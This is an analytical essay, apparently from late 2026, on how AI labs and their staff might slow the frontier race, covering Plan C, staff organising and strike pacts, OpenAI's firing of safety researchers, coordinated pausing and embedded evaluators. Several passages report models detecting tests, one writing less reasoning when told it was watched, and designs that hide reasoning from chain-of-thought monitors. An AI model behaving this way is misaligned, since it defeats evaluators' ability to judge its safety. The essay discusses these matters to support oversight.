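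*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length from Alexander's reply to Buterin on X. Alexander favours bargains in which everyone wins. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that people who have tried their hardest to reach a bargain and failed should then press the better side to "unilaterally surrender".

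This shows that Alexander doesn't want a race for its own sake, but it doesn't explain how to identify the better side when each company thinks well of itself. Some companies may still be more careful than others, and an employee has to judge which ones are. Buterin's warning gives her a reason to rely more on outsiders' opinions of her employer than on her colleagues'.

### Is the careful company a lesser evil?

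Alexander gave Buterin four analogies. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not want their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like nobody to have nuclear weapons but doesn't think a country should scrap its own while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it so that bad people do not dominate it.

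Pace finds other comparisons closer. In one, the Mexican government discovers that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A second group is also arming, and plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build a competitor that is just as deadly, and plan to fix it once everyone has joined. In the last, an AI safety company starts to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its rival's and "slightly smarter about safety". Pace asks whether an employee should stay.

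Pace has found a real weakness in Alexander's examples. The careful company's AI might kill everybody, whereas a Democratic victory carries no serious risk of that. But the Mexican example includes a government strong enough to arrest both groups. Such a government could impose Plan A, and Plan C is for a world without one. The example of the doomsday company is closer to an employee's real choice, and there the answer depends heavily on how much difference "slightly" means. If a careful company's superintelligence would be half as likely to kill everyone as a careless one's, helping the careful company is a serious option. If the chances were 95% and 97%, it would be hard to justify helping either. Nobody knows how to measure these probabilities, so two well-informed researchers could make opposite choices about the same company.

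Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less categorical than Pace. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is not sure whether it is moral to build such a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances, and he faults Amodei by that standard. In a September interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and Amodei responded by discussing what Coxon had meant by his warning. Alexander should probably accept Soares's condition, because he himself argues that people should work for Plan A while they prepare for Plan C.

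### What would make Plan C workable

The careful companies would first need a useful lead over the nearest company that would refuse to pause. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. OpenAI is close behind. Its GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest Claude Fable model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. But if OpenAI joined the pause, the relevant lead would be over the next company. Plan C could then have more time, provided that Anthropic trusted OpenAI to stop.

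That time would also have to be enough for alignment research, and AI could make this harder by speeding up the rest of the field. Suppose a careless company is three months behind at today's pace. If AI makes its capabilities research ten times faster, it will catch up in about nine days. If AI also makes alignment research ten times faster, those nine days are still worth three months of today's work. But if alignment research only doubles in speed, they are worth 18 days. In November, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which is discouraging. Supporters of Plan C would want AI systems to speed up alignment research at least as much as capabilities research.

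The companies would also have to recognise the dangerous point before they passed it. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic found that its original scaling policy had not produced agreement about how much risk particular models posed. A credible Plan C would need tests that work even when the model detects them, and a result chosen in advance that would trigger the pause.

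Even then, the people in charge might not stop. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* describes a likely temptation to continue during the period when a model might be dangerous but is not yet plainly so, and a more frightening competitor is still training its own. According to the same discussion, a company probably could not easily find harmless work for all its capabilities researchers.

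Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. It held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November he postponed pretraining of the next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to areas such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. So a company can find safety work for at least some of its capabilities engineers. But smaller-scale research continued, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the real one.

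Anthropic also took both of these steps alone. Within hours, Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, but their posts did not commit them to stop at any particular point. The most convincing evidence for Plan C would be a rehearsal in which two or more leading companies stopped their largest training runs together for a month, let outside evaluators confirm it, and published what their alignment researchers achieved. Anthropic could provide a smaller piece of evidence sooner by reporting in January what its reassigned staff had accomplished in six weeks.

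## The case for organising inside the companies

A researcher who stays at her company can refuse to do particular work. If enough colleagues refuse with her, the company has to change its plan, manage without them or dismiss them. People who favour organising think this gives staff more power than resigning does. Someone who resigns has nothing left to withhold and no longer sees what the company is planning. Strikers can return to work once the company meets their demands, and strike again if it breaks its word. They also keep their jobs if the strike succeeds, so more people may be willing to join.

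*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes two disputes in which it seems to have mattered whether the company still needed the workers. More than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a joint letter asking for better severance pay. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, and when they sent those, nothing happened. At Meta, more than 1,600 employees, whose work the company still needed, signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI models. Meta then said that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. This was a small concession, and the two groups had made different demands.

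### Alexander's proposal

In his November post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that two or more employees of an AI company could form a group, announce it and start making demands together. He does not expect them to form a traditional union, which in the United States would usually have to win a secret ballot of the workforce. If "union" sounded too hostile, they could call their group a research council. American labour law gives such groups some protection, but Alexander's argument depends mainly on how scarce AI staff are. If a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, he argues, the company will want to negotiate regardless of what the law requires.

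Most of his suggested demands would let a company keep building AI. Staff could insist that it admit embedded evaluators by a fixed date. They could ask it to disclose how it allocates its computing power and the information needed to measure the pace of recursive self-improvement. They could also ask for larger safety teams and better protection for whistleblowers. A fixed date for admitting evaluators would have been useful in October, when OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details "in the coming weeks", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

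Alexander suggests starting with recursive self-improvement because it threatens researchers' own jobs. Researchers who dismiss talk of extinction may still want to know when their employer plans to replace them. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that his union is taking a similar approach, campaigning on job security first and hoping to make "more powerful demands" later.

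Alexander argues that staff who trust their managers also have a reason to organise, because doing so would make the company's promises more believable. Rivals cannot easily check a promise not to train a certain kind of model, but organised staff can. If the staff are known to investigate broken promises and complain about them loudly, their silence gives rivals some reassurance. Staff outnumber embedded evaluators and are probably harder to mislead about their own projects. But the company pays them, and they often own its shares, so a suspicious rival would probably want evaluators as well.

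### A strike pact between two labs

Alexander's main example concerns a type of model called a looped transformer. AI agents usually reason by writing out their intermediate steps in text, known as a chain of thought, which researchers can read for signs that a model is misbehaving. A looped transformer runs its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next piece of text. More of its reasoning can therefore take place in numbers that nobody knows how to read. The pact would work like this:

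1. OpenAI's leaders order their researchers to switch to a looped transformer.
2. Organised staff at OpenAI question the order or refuse to carry it out.
3. Sam Altman replies that OpenAI has no choice, because otherwise Anthropic will build one first and beat it.
4. The organisers call their counterparts at Anthropic and ask whether they would strike if Anthropic built one.
5. Anthropic's staff say that they would. OpenAI's staff can now tell Altman that neither company will get the model built.

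Each group threatens only its own employer, and neither has to trust the other company's managers. The pact removes the excuse that the closest rival will do it anyway. Altman should be relieved if he ordered the design only out of fear of Anthropic, but if he wanted it because it performs better, he would have to defend it on those grounds.

The pact does nothing about Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek, as Alexander acknowledges. Suppose, for illustration, that the new design is worth three months of progress. If OpenAI alone gives it up, it falls three months behind Anthropic. If both give it up, the gap between them stays the same, but each loses three months against everyone else. They would still be ahead of Meta if it is now six months behind, but not if it is two months behind. Alexander hopes that such a deal would give the rest of the industry a standard to adopt and governments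 a starting point. He thinks that, in an extreme case, two staff bodies could negotiate the beginnings of a pause and force it on their employers.

Anthropic's staff would also have to find out if their company broke the pact, which might be hard if a small team did the work in secret. The phone call could be risky too, because the organisers might have to discuss an unreleased design with a competitor's staff. The example resembles real events. OpenAI had recently changed its models to think for longer before each piece of the chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October had been raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor models.

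### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the best-known attempt to organise across companies over safety. According to The Irish Times, it began as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers hold their employers to safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin announced it two days after Coxon's resignation and encouraged people who were staying to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Alexander reported that by November it was supporting interested employees and looking into ways to do more. Neither account gives the coalition's size or mentions a strike or negotiation it has led.

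A dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google told the newspaper that colleagues had discussed organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and six of them said that workers were urging top executives to pause. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

The July letter gives a rough idea of how many people a safety organisation might recruit. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signers and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. But Amodei also signed, and Fortune (2026) reported that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta did too. Signing takes less courage when the boss has signed, so far fewer than 1,386 may be ready to strike. Alexander's plan needs only a few dozen people at each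 company, if they are the right ones.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have gone further towards a formal union, mainly because of military contracts. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. Hundreds of employees signed a letter of protest, but it did not reverse the deal. On 5 May the London staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, which would then bargain with the company on behalf of at least 1,000 people.

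Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists what they wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military
- the return of a promise, which Google had dropped, not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each person to refuse work on moral grounds

Only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on union recognition at DeepMind in Britain, and news reports said that 98% were in favour. The reports described this as DeepMind's British staff voting to unionise, but a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage. Union members can be expected to want their union recognised, so the result is weak evidence of what their colleagues want.

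Google refused the request two weeks later but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters reported that if the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition. DeepMind told its staff that the talks might lead to a vote open to everyone eligible, and that joining a union would not affect how it treated them, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. The vote had still not taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it was coming soon. The unions would represent 1,200 people if more voted yes than no, and the organisers hoped that over half the office would take part.

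The unions might win the vote and still be unable to bargain over military work. According to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), DeepMind said it had declined to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", which were not the staff's main complaints. The company now argues that staff can negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also noted that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions.

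DeepMind employees have discussed "research strikes", in which they would keep doing their other work but avoid anything likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. This could appeal to people who fear a race, because it would delay the next Gemini whatever the strikers' reasons. Existing services would keep running, so customers might hardly notice the strike at first, though managers would notice if rivals pulled ahead.

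Sofia Liguori, who worked at DeepMind on routing electricity more efficiently, helped to organise the union drive and resigned in October. "We should have gone on strike this year," she told Democracy Now!, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. After Google announced the Pentagon contract, she had stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday, but she did so alone. When she left, she published a DeepMind contract that barred researchers for life from criticising the company. Her resignation seems to have helped the employees who stayed. DeepMind is now looking to change the ban, according to Steinhorn, and those employees think the bad publicity may have made managers more cautious with the organisers.

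Liguori's aims differ from those of people who fear extinction. She thinks that attention to "rogue" models lets leaders avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. If Google gave up its military contracts, the union would have won its main demand, but Gemini would keep improving as before. Still, a right to refuse work on moral grounds could serve both groups, since one researcher might use it to avoid a weapons project and another to avoid working on a model that nobody can monitor.

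### Shares and divided opinions

Unions have always been rare in technology. Steinhorn cites American figures showing that union membership is 3.7% in computer and mathematical jobs, against 10% in other industries, and attributes the difference partly to high pay and stock options. A researcher with $5 million of her employer's shares loses $250,000 if a strike lowers their price by 5%. But wealth may also make people braver, because a long-serving employee who has already sold some shares can better afford to lose her job than a recent recruit whose shares have not vested.

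Staff also differ in how far they trust their leaders. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic are more "Dario-pilled", meaning that they are more devoted to Dario Amodei and his mission than staff elsewhere are to their own leaders. The same person said that some Anthropic employees still favour organising, and that they worry partly about corporate governance that would centralise power. The DeepMind organisers want to act before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

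### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, traces the case to a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which led the company to suspect a leak. Its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected that they had passed details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages. The three deny breaking any rules.

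According to Understanding AI, the three said OpenAI had given them different reasons. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said he had lost his job "because of the way I communicated with METR", and that nobody had put this in writing. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

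On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had also found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not say what that breach was. They also said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for speaking up.

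Most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, according to Mowshowitz, while OpenAI's own staff didn't comment. Alexander thinks OpenAI was most likely angry about the leak and dismissed people close to it to make a point. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A company that had found a real breach might keep the details private to protect its secrets and the people involved. But a company that was punishing critics would also have reason to be vague, as Understanding AI suggests, because it could hardly admit to retaliation.

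The case weakens Alexander's argument that scarcity protects researchers. All three were prominent, and Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI still dismissed them together and accepted the bad publicity. It might hesitate to dismiss thirty people, but a new organisation starts with two or three members. Google has dismissed a larger group, firing 28 employees in 2024 who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

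Organisers can also draw the opposite lesson, that OpenAI's staff needed to organise before October. A staff organisation could have sent a representative to the meetings about the phones and insisted on written reasons. It could also have asked for someone both sides trusted to examine the evidence in confidence, so that remaining staff would know whether their colleagues had leaked secrets or merely annoyed the company.

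## The case for companies slowing down together

A staff organisation can bargain with one employer, or with two if its members have allies at a rival. An agreement among the companies could cover every frontier company, and none would fall behind by joining. If five labs each spend an extra three months testing and repairing their next model, their order stays the same and their customers get safer models three months later. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use extra time to run the labs more carefully, work on alignment, study what happens inside the models and test them for longer.

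Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough for a slowdown. They would include the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. But he complained that the chief executives do not want to take any steps unilaterally. Proposals for a slowdown differ in how much a company must do before it knows what its rivals will do, and in who could enforce its commitments.

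### One company stops first

The loosest design is the limited unilateral pause, which Irving set out in his reply to Alexander. One lab announces that it has stopped capabilities research, under its own definition, and moves those researchers to alignment and products. It invites the other labs to stop too, and resumes capabilities research if none of them does.

The company could start next week because it has nothing to negotiate. It keeps selling its products, which may even improve faster with more engineers working on them. It also signs no agreement with a competitor, which should make the pause easier to reconcile with competition law. The company loses roughly the length of the pause plus the time needed to restart, but its alignment researchers gain something in exchange.

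It is hard to decide how long the pause should last. A rival that expects the company to resume after six weeks can keep working and gain six weeks. A longer pause would be a more serious invitation to rivals to join, but the company could lose its lead. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company could give its rivals less reason to wait out the pause by offering to renew it each month for as long as enough of them take part.

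Anthropic will extend the delay of its next pretraining run if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Freedom Bunker, so the restart depends on Anthropic's own work and not on which other companies join. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reported that Amodei hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's measures, but he doesn't seem to have offered them a longer delay in return.

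### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that makes a conditional commitment promises to stop only once enough others have promised the same. This is less risky for the company than stopping first, but the promise is easy to make and the company may never have to act on it.

Whether companies' promises to stop together work depends on the exact condition attached. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each promise to stop once the other two have stopped. Even if all three are sincere, none will ever stop, because each is waiting for the others. If each instead promises to stop on 1 March if the other two have made the same promise by 1 February, all three stop together. Each promise also has to name the other companies. A company that promised to stop when "the other leading labs" did could continue as long as it could point to somebody still training.

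No chief executive seems to have published a promise as exact as that. Altman has told his staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside rivals. Hassabis told Bloomberg in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, though a single small country could prevent that by refusing. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. But OpenAI would presumably decide which projects fit that description.

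Amodei is more guarded. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. A pause by everyone would remove only his worry about authoritarian states, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, a question Alexander had already asked.

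Researchers could try the same mechanism without their employers' consent. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* is an early proposal for a pledge in which researchers would conditionally pause AI development, at some personal risk.

### A failed test that stops everyone

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, tied the decision to evidence about the models. Their scheme has five steps:

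1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put safety precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

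As of 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested early versions of Claude and found no sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it remained unclear what developers should do if a later test did find them.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary, and developers face only public pressure to do it. In the second, developers agree beforehand on the conditions for a joint pause. In the third, they have a single auditor test their models and agree to pause if any member's model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

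A company that tests its own models has a reason not to look hard for failures, since finding one would halt its work and embarrass it in front of competitors. A company that had fallen behind might instead be tempted to declare a failure so that everyone else has to stop while it catches up. A shared auditor would reduce both problems, but it would hold a great deal of power and learn every member's secrets.

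The Hugging Face attack would have been a good occasion to use this scheme. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Under coordinated pausing, the other labs might have stopped training agents for cyberattacks until they had shown they could contain them. OpenAI halted some of its training in August, but no agreement required the other labs to do the same.

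### What the July letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that lab employees published in July 2026, asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An early count gave 1,171 signers. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported 1,224 the day after publication, and the number kept rising. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

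Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the senior signers included four of Amodei's co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines.

The signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacked the tools to do so. Someone happy with the current pace of AI development could agree, because the tools would be useful if things got worse. The signers did not commit to slowing down, asked nothing of their own companies, and proposed no limit or date.

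Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to begin designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao of Meta asked for responsibility and thoughtfulness but did not mention slowing down. The letter is therefore good evidence that senior people at rival companies want a slowdown to be possible, but we can't infer much from it about how many would accept one now.

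### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei did want a slower pace now when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He defined pacing in a way that lets training continue, however. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
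2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that they complied.

The steps need not come strictly in order. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that laws take time, so companies should work together on voluntary standards until then. He also wants tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft of American models. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto. Amodei could reply that a longer American lead leaves more time to slow down safely, but China has little reason to welcome that.

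The other chief executives supported the aim more than the plan. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, as Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply fully endorsed the plan and that Musk's outlined no specific policy. Anthropic was also careful, writing in its share prospectus that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

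In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarised his five proposals:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block a model that fails
- embedded evaluators with employee-like access
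- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successors
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further

He wants the states to be free to go beyond these rules, and he wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The waiting period is the most original of the five. Amodei compares it with the control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps a loop from accelerating out of control and gives people time to study each model before it helps to build the next. It slows fast research much more than slow research. For example, if a hypothetical lab takes 90 days to build each new model with help from the last, a 90-day wait cuts its output from about four generations a year to two. If AI reduces the building time to ten days, the lab could build 36 generations a year without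 the wait, but fewer than four with it.

Anthropic now applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, with an exemption for safety work. In the same example, that would still allow 15 generations a year. A waiting period also limits only how often a new generation can start to help. A lab could use older models in the meantime, and each generation could be a bigger jump than the last.

Anthropic has also taken steps that don't depend on other companies doing the same. According to Freedom Bunker, it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reported that it also delayed using one advanced model internally. No head of a rival frontier lab seems to have promised a similar delay in the days after the essay appeared.

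### Bans and treaties

Some politicians and researchers think pacing is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's second essay by promoting a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, so a company could not resume developing it after a few months of safety work.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty under which countries would halt dangerous advances until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's safe applications. The institute has long warned about superintelligence. A treaty could bind Chinese companies, unlike an agreement among American ones. But it would probably take the longest to negotiate,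 and Amodei fears that much more dangerous agents could exist within a year.

### What the companies would stop doing

An agreement to stop capabilities research must define what counts as capabilities research. In Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a pause proposes a simple rule that companies stop training new AIs while everyone keeps using existing ones.

That line still permits a good deal of progress. Engineers can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer. Making it cheaper to run for customers also frees chips for experiments. Other work is hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions is a way of aligning it, but it also makes the model a much better product. If every lab writes its own definition, as Irving's design allows, each will probably conclude that its favourite projects are harmless.

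Anthropic's 14-day rule sorts work by purpose, allowing a new model to help with safety research before it helps build a stronger model. But if the model writes a faster program for processing training data, the capabilities team can use that program as easily as the safety team can.

Companies could avoid some of these arguments by agreeing that no member will build a model that scores above a certain level on a test, whatever methods it uses. They would then need a test that they all trust.

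### When a pause would begin and end

A pause triggered by a failed safety test has the same problem as Plan C, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access to models, including their internal workings.

The companies could instead agree to pause when AI begins to speed up their research too much. In late 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's range of uncertainty ran from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's report alongside Anthropic's scaling policy and thought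 the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

If several labs had agreed to pause when progress doubled in speed, they could have argued about that result for weeks. The best estimate was at the threshold, and a company that wanted to continue could truthfully have said that the real figure might be 1.3. An agreement would need to specify who decides whether the threshold has been reached, and whether companies pause when the evidence is uncertain.

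Deciding when to end a pause raises similar problems. Irving's pause ends if rivals decline the invitation. Amodei's waiting period ends after a set number of days unless a qualified agency extends it. A date is easy to check, but the alignment work may not be finished by then. Companies could set a safety milestone, as Alaga and Schuett proposed, but after several expensive months they would be tempted to be lenient in judging whether they had met it.

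### Who would have to join

As in Plan C, a group of companies can pause only until the nearest outsider catches up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American labs stopped together, they would probably have less than a year before Chinese companies caught up, and even less if those companies stole or copied their work. Including the Chinese companies would remove that limit, but more companies could then refuse or cheat.

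An agreement's list of members could quickly go out of date. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said late in 2026 that its MAI-2 Base model was "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one measure. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would have left Microsoft free to continue. It might be better to cover any company that trains a model above an agreed size or score, though a company that hadn't signed would not have to comply unless a government required it.

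### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedding outside evaluators is the only one of Amodei's proposals that two leading labs have begun to carry out. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. With a few exceptions, staff may speak to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

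Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models must meet. The evaluator needs enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. It must also be financially and operationally independent of the company, able to see how the company trained its models and how their safeguards work, and free to publish what it finds.

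METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can black out information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks that was justified. Reviewers in Anthropic's two lower tiers have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI tried a more restricted arrangement. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one person from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

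An evaluator that works inside two labs could be very useful during a pause. METR could confirm to Anthropic that OpenAI had stopped, and vice versa, without revealing what either was building. Evaluators can also notice things that no agreed measurement covers, such as a team that has quietly moved to another project.

They would still miss a lot under the current terms. Anthropic does not show METR the architecture of its models, meaning how it builds up their layers of calculations. METR therefore might not know if the company had broken a promise to avoid looped transformers, the hard-to-monitor design in Alexander's strike example, although some of Anthropic's staff would. METR has proposed that labs allow private interviews with employees, which could help with this kind of problem.

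The small number of evaluators is another difficulty. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell noted that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of scrutinised practice. A small team has to choose what to look at and may spend most of its time keeping up.

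The evaluators also have to tell outsiders what they found, soon enough for them to act on it. Anthropic redacted the part of METR's acceleration report on what might stop AI research from speeding up further. Mowshowitz concluded that neither company had given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, largely because both have intellectual property to protect. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. That delay may be acceptable for a report, but during a pause each company would want to know within days if another had resumed.

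### Counting computing power

Companies could also report how they use their chips. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of operations, which an inspector can estimate by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of the time it is busy and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second, and are busy 40% of the time, would perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. An agreement could forbid training runs above a limit of about that size. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the cloud companies that rent them out also keep records.

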